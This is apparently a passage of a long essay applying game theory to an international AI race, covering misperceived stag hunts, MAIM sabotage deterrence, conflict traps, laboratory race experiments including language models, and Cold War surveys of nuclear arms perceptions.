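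When the two states really disagree about the danger, information about the rival helps only if it shows that the rival is willing to hold back. If B sees a stag hunt and learns that A sees an arms race, the risk rises from 10 to 15 per cent. Evidence about AI would help if it persuaded A to raise its C above 0.76. Abraham and colleagues want coordination to rest on common knowledge of the global risks, but common knowledge that one side still sees an arms race would not help.

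Evidence about the danger might not change A's C much, because C also depends on how much better victory is than defeat. A reader commenting on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has a personal reason to want it soon. Such a leader could accept every warning about loss of control and still have a low C.

It may be easier to make losing less frightening. Suppose the two states guarantee the loser 25 per cent of the prize, which lowers W to 0.75. A, still with a C of 0.5, now gets 0.63 if both hold back and 0.61 if it races alone, so it is now playing a stag hunt. If A races, B, still with a C of 1.5, gets 0.312 by holding back and 0.306 by racing too, so holding back is now B's dominant move. If A knows this, both hold back, although neither has changed its mind about the danger.

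The losing state has to believe the winner's promise of restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines this problem using signalling games in which one state moves towards a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. Both states know that using this advantage against the rival's sovereignty would be the rival's worst outcome, but only the leading state knows whether it would want to do so. The rival can therefore be wrong about what the leading state would do after winning. A state can agree with its rival about the danger, know that they agree, and still race because it fears what would follow defeat.

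That fear may also be exaggerated. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not give any state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, and that even a country with a huge economic and military lead could not safely invade one. If Fearon is right and governments believe him, W is below 1 for any state with a secure nuclear arsenal, and nobody has to promise anything.

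### Who leads, and who is right

So far the two states have been level. Suppose instead that one leads by 0.2, slightly more than a racer gains by giving up safety. The leader will hold back against a careful rival at any C from 0 upwards. If the leader's C is above 0.70, it will also hold back against a racing rival. The laggard needs a C above 1.57 to hold back against a careful rival and above 3.63 to hold back against a racing one.

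| Leader's C | Laggard's C | If each knows the other's view | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Both race | 15% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Only the laggard races | 7% |
| 0.5 | 3 | Both restrain, or both race | 0% or 15% |
| 3 | 0.5 | Only the laggard races | 7% |
| 1.5 | 3 | Both restrain | 0% |
| 3 | 1.5 | Only the laggard races | 7% |

Whether fear does more good in the leader or the laggard can depend on how strong it is. Moderate fear does more good in the leader, because a leader with a C of 1.5 holds back and will probably still win, while a laggard with the same C races. At a C of 1.6, the laggard would also hold back if the leader did. Strong fear can do more good in the laggard, as in the third row, because the leader is willing to match its restraint.

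In that third row, the two states' values of C differ by a factor of six, but both states have stag hunt preferences. If each assumed that the other shared its C, the leader would expect the laggard to race and would race itself, while the laggard would expect the leader to hold back and would hold back too. The risk of catastrophe would then be 13 per cent. Learning each other's true values makes joint restraint possible, and neither state needs to be more than 20 per cent sure that the other will hold back in order to do the same. Awareness of disagreement therefore makes things worse when it reveals that a rival will race regardless, but not in every case.

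If the United States is ahead and unworried, and China is behind and very frightened, the two would therefore have a good chance of agreeing on restraint. The model no longer applies if Washington sees a deadlock, in which it gains from a joint race. China's fear would then not be enough to bring about an agreement.

(Positions matter less in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. There, a state that builds alone always gets superintelligence first, so the point at which the game becomes a stag hunt does not depend on who is ahead.)

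States act on the C they believe in, but their payoffs depend on the true C. Suppose the two are level again and the true C is 3. If A wrongly believes it to be 0.5 and races while B holds back, A gets 0.27 instead of 0.50 and B gets 0.02 instead of 0.50. If the true C is instead 0.5 and B wrongly believes it to be 3, A races and B holds back. B then gets 0.08 less than if both had raced, and A gets 0.18 more. Underestimating the danger therefore does more harm than overestimating it, and most of the loss falls on the other side. A model that counted the benefits of faster progress would make this comparison less one-sided.

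Whether B gains by joining A's race also depends on the true value of C. B believes C is 1.5 and expects to gain 0.03 by joining. It gains 0.08 if the true C is 0.5, but loses 0.04 if the true C is 3. B's joining lowers the two states' combined payoff whatever the true C is, even if it is zero.

### Sabotage as a third move

A state that sees the race as shared suicide has no good choice when its rival races. Holding back is worth 0.02 to it and racing is worth −0.03, so it will naturally look for another option.

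*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if a state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM is already the default, and that states can make it more stable by agreeing on this escalation ladder and letting inspectors in. For the deterrent to hold, each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge.

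*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two possible motives for sabotage: fear of the rival's advantage and fear of a misaligned system. So a state might sabotage its rival whether it sees the contest as an arms race or as one that would destroy them both.

However, the two states would not accept the same losses to carry out an attack. Suppose that A is racing and an attack by B has an even chance of forcing A back to a careful pace. If B's C is 3, success raises its payoff from 0.02 to 0.50, so the attempt is worth about 0.24. If B's C is 0.5, B would race anyway, and success raises its payoff from 0.35 to 0.53 because it would be racing alone, so the attempt is worth only about 0.09.

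Now suppose that retaliation and the risk of war would reduce B's payoff by 0.15. If A thinks that B shares its view of the race, A concludes that an attack would not benefit B and treats B's threat as a bluff. But B has a C of 3, so it attacks. When sabotage is possible, A is in danger if it doesn't know how frightened B is. A might also misread the attack as a bid for the lead, since that is the main reason to attack in A's table.

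Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats a bluff as a serious possibility, noting that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. He breaks the MAIM argument into three claims, with China making the threat and the United States racing: China expects an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally (about 70 per cent), China then attacks effectively enough to delay the United States by at least six months (60 per cent), and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Together these give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM describes what will happen.

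The first and third of these claims are about the game each state thinks it is playing. Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If China has those doubts, it may never issue the threat. Even if it does, the United States may not believe the threat if it thinks that the race can be won and that the danger is a hoax.

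### Threatening a state that expects to win

Suppose A does believe the threat. If A races and the attack succeeds, A ends up at a careful pace and gets 0.50, the same as if it had held back. If the attack fails, A races alone and gets 0.53. So racing is never worse for A than holding back, however likely the attack is to succeed.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on.

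The threat deters A only if an attack would hurt A beyond setting it back. If the attack has an even chance of success, an extra loss of 0.03 is enough. If it succeeds one time in five, the extra loss must be about 0.11. These figures are low because A gains so little by racing against a careful rival. If σ is 0.1, a racer is much more likely to win, and the figures rise to 0.13 and 0.53. A also has to believe that B will hold back in return. If A expects B to race ahead while attacking, the loss required at even odds (with σ at 0.2) rises from 0.03 to 0.08.

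In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that sabotage could inflict a large enough loss to deter a rival. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably reached only 11 per cent of those it could have hit. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other, and both carried on with AI at a slower pace. A state that expects world dominance will probably accept a delay. To deter it, the attacker would have to threaten targets outside AI. This would be a shift from denial, where an attack makes the project fail, to punishment, where it makes the state suffer. MIRI considers punishment more dangerous.

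Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a threat can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival has to spend money on protection instead of research. The threat can also target the riskiest methods, such as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. If the rival switches to safer methods, the 15 per cent risk falls even though the race continues. This seems to be their best answer, because it does not require A to change its mind about the danger or its chance of winning.

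Deterrence by sabotage requires B to see what A is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that nations will find this harder than the proposal assumes. MIRI adds that AI research may be automated so gradually that no single step justifies an attack, or so fast that there is no time for one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, recursive self-improvement takes months or years to reach superintelligence, and that vague limits can also deter, as they do for cyberattacks on power grids. They would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because B can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see what A is doing.

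Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also criticises the comparison with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Delaney doubt that retaliation would be reliable or that a victim could identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on neither, since a state attacks its rival's project before it is finished. That answers the objection about the mechanism, but if A cannot tell sabotage from an accident, or B from a criminal gang, it learns nothing from the attack about how frightened B is.

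A state that expects to win will probably protect its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat such protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation that a rival was belligerent. Yet a state that sees a stag hunt might also protect its data centres, because it fears theft or distrusts its rival, and the rival could then mistake it for a state that sees an arms race.

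Other writers at RAND want states to become more resilient to promote stability. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on how the nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If resilience let a state survive its rival's success with a quarter of the prize, it would have the same effect in the model as the 25 per cent guarantee, but the loser would not have to rely on the winner's promise.

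## Whether watching the rival corrects the mistake

In the pairings above, a state can be wrong about how its rival sees the race. It may not notice the mistake even after years of watching the rival, because its own moves affect what it sees.

### A false belief that looks true

Suppose that A and B both see a stag hunt, with C at 1.5, but A believes that B sees an arms race.

1. A expects B to race, so it starts racing.
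2. B was willing to hold back, but it sees A racing, so it races too.
3. A learns that B is racing, takes this as proof that it was right, and carries on.

Game theorists call a belief like A's self-confirming. It is false, but nothing that happens while A acts on it will contradict it.

| How B sees the game | B's reply if A races | B's reply if A holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Races | Races |
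| Stag hunt | Races | Holds back |
| Shared suicide | Holds back | Holds back |

As long as A races, it cannot tell whether B sees an arms race or a stag hunt. It can learn only that B does not see shared suicide. Suppose A starts out 85 per cent sure that B sees an arms race, and gives a stag hunt 5 per cent and shared suicide 10 per cent. When B races, A should rule out shared suicide, which leaves it 94 per cent sure that B sees an arms race. So A becomes more confident in its mistaken view of B even if it reasons correctly.

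A could find out by holding back, and it need not lose much by doing so. If B learns A's move before choosing its own, holding back gets A 0.50 if B sees a stag hunt and 0.17 if B sees an arms race. Racing gets A 0.20 in both cases. Leaving shared suicide aside, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance that B sees a stag hunt.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

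In 1976 Jervis set out two explanations of hostility between states. In the spiral model, a security dilemma drives two states to arm although neither is aggressive, so threats create the hostility they were meant to guard against. The usual example is the run-up to the First World War. In the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive and looking for weakness, so a concession invites it to demand more. The usual example is the Munich agreement of 1938.

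The two models recommend opposite policies, but almost anything a rival does will fit both.

| What A sees | In the spiral model | In the deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| A arms, and B arms too | A frightened B | B was always hostile, and A armed just in time |
| A arms, and B backs down | B never wanted a contest | The threat worked |
| A makes a concession, and B does not | B missed it or did not believe it | B took it for weakness |
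| A makes a concession, and so does B | B wanted peace too | B is playing for time, or A's earlier threats worked |

American limits on chip exports are a case in point. If China responds by building its own chip industry, an official who believes in deterrence will say that China always meant to do this and that the limits came none too soon. An official who believes in spirals will say, as Paraná does, that the limits caused it. More news about Chinese chip factories will not settle the argument, because both officials expected the factories. It would help more to know what China does when the United States eases off, although the table shows that even this leaves room for dispute. (Scott Plous later ran an experiment on conciliatory moves of this kind.)

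### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three things a state may not know about its rival. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the rival wants or is capable of. Misperception is misreading the rival's move, a narrower meaning than Sasaki and Kijima give the word. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen, or how much it currently trusts the state.

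They illustrate all three with Athens and Sparta. Sparta mistrusted Athens if it did not know whether Athens wanted to dominate the Peloponnese. It misperceived Athens if a junior Athenian commander acted more aggressively than his leaders wished and Sparta took this for policy. There was a misunderstanding if Athens built ships to preserve the status quo and thought Sparta understood this, when Sparta saw a threat.

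To find out what these do over time, Acemoglu and Wolitzky model two players who meet repeatedly. As in their simpler game, each player is either a normal stag hunter or a bad type that always races. The players take turns moving first, and in each round the second player responds to what it thinks the first one did. The second player has a small chance of mistaking restraint for racing, but it never mistakes racing for restraint.

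In an illustrative example, a normal player gets 1 if both hold back, 0 if both race, 0.5 for racing alone and −1 for holding back alone. Each player initially puts a 20 per cent chance on the other being bad, and 5 per cent of restrained moves look like racing. A normal second player copies what it thinks it saw. A first player that holds back therefore averages 0.9 against a normal rival and −1 against a bad one, while one that races gets 0 against either. The first player holds back if it thinks the chance of a bad rival is below 47 per cent.

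Now let both players be normal, and suppose that B misreads A's very first move. If neither can see what the other saw, this happens:

1. A holds back, but B sees racing. B now thinks that A is 83 per cent likely to be bad.
2. B goes first in the second round, and races. A doesn't know about B's error. It allows for the possibility that B misread the first move, or that it has just misread B's, but it still puts the chance that B is bad at 72 per cent.
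3. A races in the third round. B learns nothing from this, because a normal A that was frightened and a bad A would both have raced. B stays at 83 per cent and races again.

Both players then race in every later round. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this a conflict trap. More watching will not end it, because a frightened player now acts the same way as a hostile one. Each player can also sincerely claim that the other started it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army: "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence."

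The result is different if both can see how B read the first move, for example because B publishes its intelligence estimates. B still races in the second round, but A knows why and still thinks B is only 20 per cent likely to be bad. So A holds back again in the third round. B has a 95 per cent chance of reading this move correctly. If it does, it knows that A is normal, because a bad player never holds back, and it stops racing. If B misreads the move again, A can try again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal players who can see each other's errors are sure to reach lasting peace eventually.

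### How much depends on the assumptions

Each player in this model cares only about the current round, so it never holds back just to learn. A more patient government might accept a bad year to find out whether its rival would stop, and that could break the trap. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that a leader can also choose a gesture that is hard to misread. They cite Nelson Mandela, who at the 1995 World Cup wore the jersey of South Africa's rugby team, until then a symbol of apartheid.

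The assumption that a bad player never holds back matters even more, because it lets one correctly observed act of restraint restore trust. A real hostile state could hold back for a year to lull its rival, so restraint is convincing only if a hostile state would lose too much by showing the same restraint.

Players also never change type and, in the version above, never forget. In another version by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, each player knows only what its rival last did, as a new government might if it inherited a quarrel without knowing how it began. Conflict then comes in cycles. After enough rounds, a player realises that an accident has probably started a conflict by now, so being in one is little evidence about the rival, and it tries holding back again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought a series of civil wars from 1851 and hard-line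 leaders made the peace of 1957.

With the numbers above, the players try again every seven rounds. If only 1 per cent of restrained moves look like racing, instead of 5 per cent, they try again every 30 rounds. Better intelligence makes false alarms rarer but more convincing, so a conflict that starts by accident lasts longer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that accidental conflict does not disappear in this version even when errors become extremely rare, unless the initial mistrust shrinks as well.

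Better intelligence is more clearly useful in their deterrence game. There, one player prefers to attack whatever the other does, and the other wants to retaliate only against a real attack. The attacker never attacks a defender that sees perfectly, because it knows that retaliation will follow, but it sometimes attacks one that makes mistakes. With the defender's payoffs given above, an error rate of 5 per cent leads to an attack about 2.4 per cent of the time, and an error rate of 10 per cent doubles this. So a government needs some idea of whether its rival is frightened or aggressive before it can say how a new satellite will affect the chance of peace, even though it was hoping to learn this from the satellite.

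### Why AI is a hard case

Restraint in AI is easy to misread. A data centre that has stopped training more powerful models can still run at full load to serve customers, and the same chips can run a hospital's software or an army's, so outside observers may not be able to tell civilian work from military work. A state also seldom learns what its rival's analysts concluded, so most errors are of the private kind that leads to traps.

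Secrecy lets a state race while it seems to hold back, so its rival can mistake racing for restraint, an error that Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave out. Even an accurate report that the known data centres are quiet then does not prove good faith. In their model of AI development at an adjustable pace, Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more difficulty keeping to a safe pace together when they can hide new capabilities for a fixed time until deployment.

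Delayed news can do damage even when it is accurate. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each stop for good and that learn of each other's stop only after a random lag. They suggest that this model, too, may apply to states. Suppose the danger eventually grows large enough that each firm wants to stop if the other does. If news is immediate, both stop in the end. If news travels very slowly, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival finding out in time to follow.

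When news about the rival arrives faster, both firms stop, but each prefers to stop second, so the race lasts a little longer while they wait. Faster news can even make things worse up to a point. When trust is moderate, a firm that loses little by waiting for confirmation has less reason to stop first, and stopping early may no longer be an equilibrium until detection becomes faster still.

Learning takes time, and states racing to superintelligence may not have much. Suppose that each round of joint racing carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. In the example with short memories, one misreading leads to six rounds of racing before the players try again, and the risk over those six rounds is 26 per cent. In a permanent trap, the cumulative risk keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

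States don't learn much about the danger from surviving, either. Suppose a government thinks a round of racing is equally likely to carry a 15 per cent or a 1 per cent risk. If it races and nothing happens, it should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50 to 46 per cent. A less careful government might conclude that the warnings were a hoax.

### Knowing what the rival can do

States also watch each other to find out who is ahead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) ask whether this makes a race safer. They add luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In a highly decisive race, a small lead almost guarantees victory. Decisiveness is the inverse of σ in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which a state knows nobody's capability, only its own, or both its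 own and its rival's.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck matters less to who wins. Knowing the rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. Two states that discover they are far apart compete less, while two that discover they are close cut safety drastically to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect outweighs the second unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of both capabilities is usually safer than each state knowing only its own. Openness slightly raised the risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but that model leaves out luck, which makes its race as decisive as possible.

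The Manhattan Project shows how much a mistake about capability can matter. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But this model assumes that both states know the payoffs and can be wrong only about capabilities. Counting a rival's chips does not show what the rival wants them for, and a high count could easily make a mistake about its aims worse.

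### Simulation games

Some evidence exists on how people behave in such races, though none of it comes from governments. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and some large technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide up their research effort without knowing the other teams' choices, and they can keep their own choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, often with dice.

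Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when they did, someone commonly broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Facilitators explicitly offered almost every team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever took it, even though many players worked in AI or were training to, and knew about the risks.

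In the games, building up cyber power also tended to be more destabilising than building up conventional military power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this could be because teams could build cyber power in secret, while everyone saw the conventional build-up. They add that players seemed to think cyberattacks broke fewer norms, which would also explain the difference.

These are the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the article. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The game's design also makes a race more likely, since companies pull ahead unless governments act early. The people playing Chinese leaders were mostly Europeans and Americans, so their caution about AI safety is not evidence of how China's leaders would act.

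### Laboratory races

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* was more tightly controlled. Its main analysis covers 338 people, who played online in pairs. In each round, every player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The winner received a prize of 100 points, but a winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. For someone who always played unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

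The researchers predicted that people would play safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a person's general taste for risk would matter. They found neither effect. The strongest other pattern they found was that people played unsafe more often after their rival had just done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. People who were behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns need confirmation because the researchers had not planned to test for them.

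Every player in this experiment saw the rival's last move perfectly, and unsafe play spread anyway. The spread could reflect a spiral, or players who answered unsafe play with more of it may just have noticed that it did better in every round. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment leaves out the shared catastrophe that would give rivals a common interest in restraint.

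In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with language models. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The seven models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. The models also differed in what they responded to. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each group's next move, and the rival's last move had 48 per cent of the weight in its predictions for people, 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano.

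A language model may also play without following the game. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. Today's largest models would surely do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that every sequence of moves reflects a strategy.

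In both laboratory races the two players had the same rules and the same payoffs, and the rules of the simulation games set in advance how teams could win and how everyone could lose. Players could doubt what a rival would do, but they had little chance to be wrong about which game it was playing. Pham and colleagues came closest to creating that chance. In their prompts, they told some models that rival firms do better through mutual restraint, and others that a firm can gain only at its rival's expense, but they report no results for these prompts. In a direct test, researchers would give two players different payoff tables without telling them that the tables differ, then count how many rounds the players take to find out.

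## The nuclear arms race as a clash of perceptions: surveys and experiments

Researchers tried something close to this with the nuclear arms race in the 1980s. In 1982 Bennett and Dando considered the possibility that both superpowers were arming mainly out of fear of each other, and asked why such a cycle of distrust should be so hard to break. They argued that many bad decisions come from competent analysis of the wrong question. For example, a defence ministry can carefully work out how many of its missiles would survive a surprise attack and never ask whether those missiles give the other side a reason to attack.

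A hypergame of this kind shows that fear on both sides would be enough to keep a race going. But somebody had to ask the two sides to find out whether they really were afraid, and whether either would have stopped if it had trusted the other.

### What each side wanted, and what it thought the other wanted

The psychologist Scott Plous, then at Stanford, used surveys to study how much each side valued the four possible outcomes: both countries arm, both disarm, only the United States arms, or only the Soviet Union arms. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1985) used data from the United States Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, and also reviewed public statements by American and Soviet politicians.

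Plous's data suggested that each superpower preferred mutual disarmament above all but believed that the other most wanted to arm alone. Plous called this a perceptual dilemma. Game theorists had usually modelled the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side most wants to arm alone.

A full table needs more than first choices, so the one below fills in the lower ranks by assuming that each side has stag hunt preferences but believes the other has prisoner's dilemma preferences. The American number comes first.

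| Outcome | As Washington sees it | As Moscow sees it | Actual preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the United States arms | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the Soviet Union arms | 0, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both arm | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each side arms because it expects the other to arm, like the two stag hunters in the earlier pairings who each thought the other saw an arms race. In hypergame terms, this is a stable hyper Nash equilibrium. But in the last column, mutual disarmament is also an equilibrium, worth 3 to each side.

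Each side understands its own preferences but misjudges the other's, so it needs only good evidence that the other is not tempted to arm alone.

### Matching the rival, or going first

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to supply that evidence. A state announces a small unilateral concession, carries it out on schedule, and invites but does not require the other side to respond. It then makes further concessions, larger ones if the other side responds, while keeping enough force to defend itself. Osgood called this graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

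A second paper with the same main title, Plous's *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987), reports an experiment on a strategy of this type. People played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against one of two strategies. Status Quo matched what the player did. Disarmament Initiatives began with a period of unconditional cooperation and then started matching.

Status Quo kept people competing in both games, and kept their attitudes and emotions competitive too. Disarmament Initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. (In statistics, "significantly" means that chance alone would seldom produce such a difference. The difference need not be large.)

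The payoffs in the table may explain why. Suppose a player has been arming against a rival that copies its last move. The player gets 1 in every round and sees a rival that always arms. If the player disarmed for one round, it would get 0 instead of 1, and the rival would then disarm too. But a player who thinks the rival will arm regardless has no reason to accept that loss. If the rival disarms first, the player avoids the loss. A player in a stag hunt then disarms too, while a player in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to take advantage of the rival for as long as the rival disarms unconditionally.

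A simple calculation also supports Osgood's preference for small steps. Suppose ten more rounds will follow in the earlier stag hunt where restraining alone is worth −10. A state that stops completely loses 11, compared with a joint race, if its rival carries on. If the rival responds at once, the state gains 2 in that round and in each of the next ten, or 22 in all. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a response is above one third. If the state stops only a tenth of its programme, it risks 1.1 to gain 20.2, so a chance of about 5 per cent is enough.

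This assumes that a rival's response to a small step reveals as much about its intentions as its response to a large one, which is doubtful. A hostile rival could match a cut of a tenth without giving up much, so it would take Osgood's later, larger steps to expose its hostility.

The experiment comes closer to testing mistaken payoff tables than the laboratory AI races do, since a player in a perceptual dilemma is wrong about what the rival wants. But the opponent followed a fixed rule, so the experiment does not show how long two mistaken people would take to learn what each other wants. And because the experimenter chose the games, it can show only that initiatives work better if a perceptual dilemma exists. The evidence on whether Washington and Moscow were in one comes from the survey.

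### Would anyone admit to wanting to arm alone?

*The Nuclear Arms Race: Prisoner's Dilemma or Perceptual Dilemma?* (Plous, 1993) returned to the question after the Soviet Union had broken up. A survey may not be able to distinguish between the two answers in the title.

Mutual disarmament is the best-sounding answer a senator can give, so a survey could find the pattern of a perceptual dilemma even if both superpowers were really in a prisoner's dilemma. If each understood the other perfectly well but described itself kindly, each would claim to prefer mutual disarmament and would expect the other to prefer arming alone.

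Research on everyday conflicts gives some idea of how people rank the possible outcomes. In *Mental Models at Work*, Halevy, Cohen and colleagues (2014) asked 413 adults to name the best and worst outcomes for themselves in their conflicts with other people. For the best outcome, 84 per cent chose mutual cooperation, and the rest chose competing while the other person cooperates. For the worst, 53 per cent chose cooperating while the other person competes, and 47 per cent chose mutual competition. People with more generous attitudes towards others were more likely to name mutual cooperation as best, but the choice of worst outcome was unrelated to any trait the researchers measured.

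Perhaps most people do like cooperation best. But respondents disagree about the worst outcome, a question with no answer that makes them look generous. Either way, a senator's preference for mutual disarmament is weak evidence about nuclear weapons in particular, because we would expect most people to say they prefer cooperation in most conflicts.

The Soviet evidence is weaker still. Stand-ins can report what they think Soviet leaders wanted, but the leaders might have answered differently. Public declarations are also unreliable. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, notes that Soviet supporters of arms control often had to tell critics at home that the country was strong enough to negotiate, when the better argument was that it was too weak to refuse. Some Western analysts believed them and thought Moscow was confident at a time when the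 nuclear balance heavily favoured the United States. Soviet moderates also avoided talking about foreign threats, because Stalin had used external enemies to justify repression at home. The fear that Bennett and Dando were looking for might therefore not appear in Soviet speeches.

Researchers in Australia tested Plous's idea outside the two superpowers by surveying federal parliamentarians, the Chamber of Commerce, and army and peace groups about the relationship between the United States and the Soviet Union. The groups differed, but respondents saw the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma more often than as a perceptual dilemma. They often thought both nations were aggressive, and they thought a nuclear war was not unlikely.

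This result needs caution because the Australian respondents were guessing at the preferences of two foreign countries. Someone who distrusts both superpowers will see a prisoner's dilemma whatever the two really want, and Australians could misjudge both, just as Americans could misjudge the Soviet Union. Still, these respondents had less reason than a senator to flatter American intentions, and their answers were closer to the older model. That slightly supports the suspicion that Plous's respondents described their own preferences too favourably.

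### The deadlock of 1955

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual disarmament to an arms race, but Evangelista found a case in which one side apparently did not.

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed reducing armaments and prohibiting atomic weapons. American and Soviet negotiators were close to agreement that month on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Political scientists who studied cooperation had two standard remedies for such failures, tit-for-tat and GRIT. In tit-for-tat, a state starts by cooperating and then copies its rival's last move. Plous's experiment had compared close variants of the two strategies. Both remedies assume that each side would like an agreement if it could trust the other.

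Declassified American documents suggest that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, so Evangelista calls the game a deadlock. The documents include records of National Security Council meetings in May and June 1955 and memoranda by the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. No negotiator would have volunteered such a preference, and the government long kept evidence of it secret. In 1982 Reagan administration officials refused to release much of the defence secretary's memorandum, including passages that Evangelista quotes, and he obtained the full text only in July 1989. Those passages were still secret when Plous published the senators' answers.

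A unilateral concession cannot end a deadlock, because a state that prefers to arm benefits even more from arming when its rival makes concessions. By May 1956 the Soviet Union had announced a second round of cuts to its forces. The cuts might have led a government that had misunderstood Soviet aims to reconsider its view of them, but a government that preferred to keep arming had no need to do so.

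This is strong evidence about 1955 and much weaker evidence about the 1980s. In 1955 the United States was far ahead, and a state that is far ahead has more to lose from a halt. The Soviet Union later closed much of the gap, and the two governments signed arms-control agreements, which they would hardly have done if both had always preferred to race. Plous also surveyed senators, who vote on treaties but do not run the weapons programmes. Evangelista criticises tit-for-tat for treating a government as one person and ignoring the pressures within it to arm. A working paper of December 1954 lists disagreements between the State Department and the Defense Department over arms control. Many senators could therefore have had stag-hunt preferences while the Pentagon had deadlock preferences.

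The word "disarmament" is also ambiguous, because two states can both rank mutual restraint first but have different restraints in mind. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes the Soviet position in the strategic arms reduction talks (START) of the 1980s. New American weapons threatened the land-based missiles on which Soviet forces mainly relied, and missile defences might one day stop whatever survived a first strike. Moscow therefore pushed for mutual limits on both kinds of high-technology weapon, as the best way to neutralise the American lead. The Soviet Union might have preferred such limits to any other outcome, even if Washington considered them worse than continuing the arms race. Survey respondents who are asked about "mutual disarmament" in general don't have to specify which side's version they mean.

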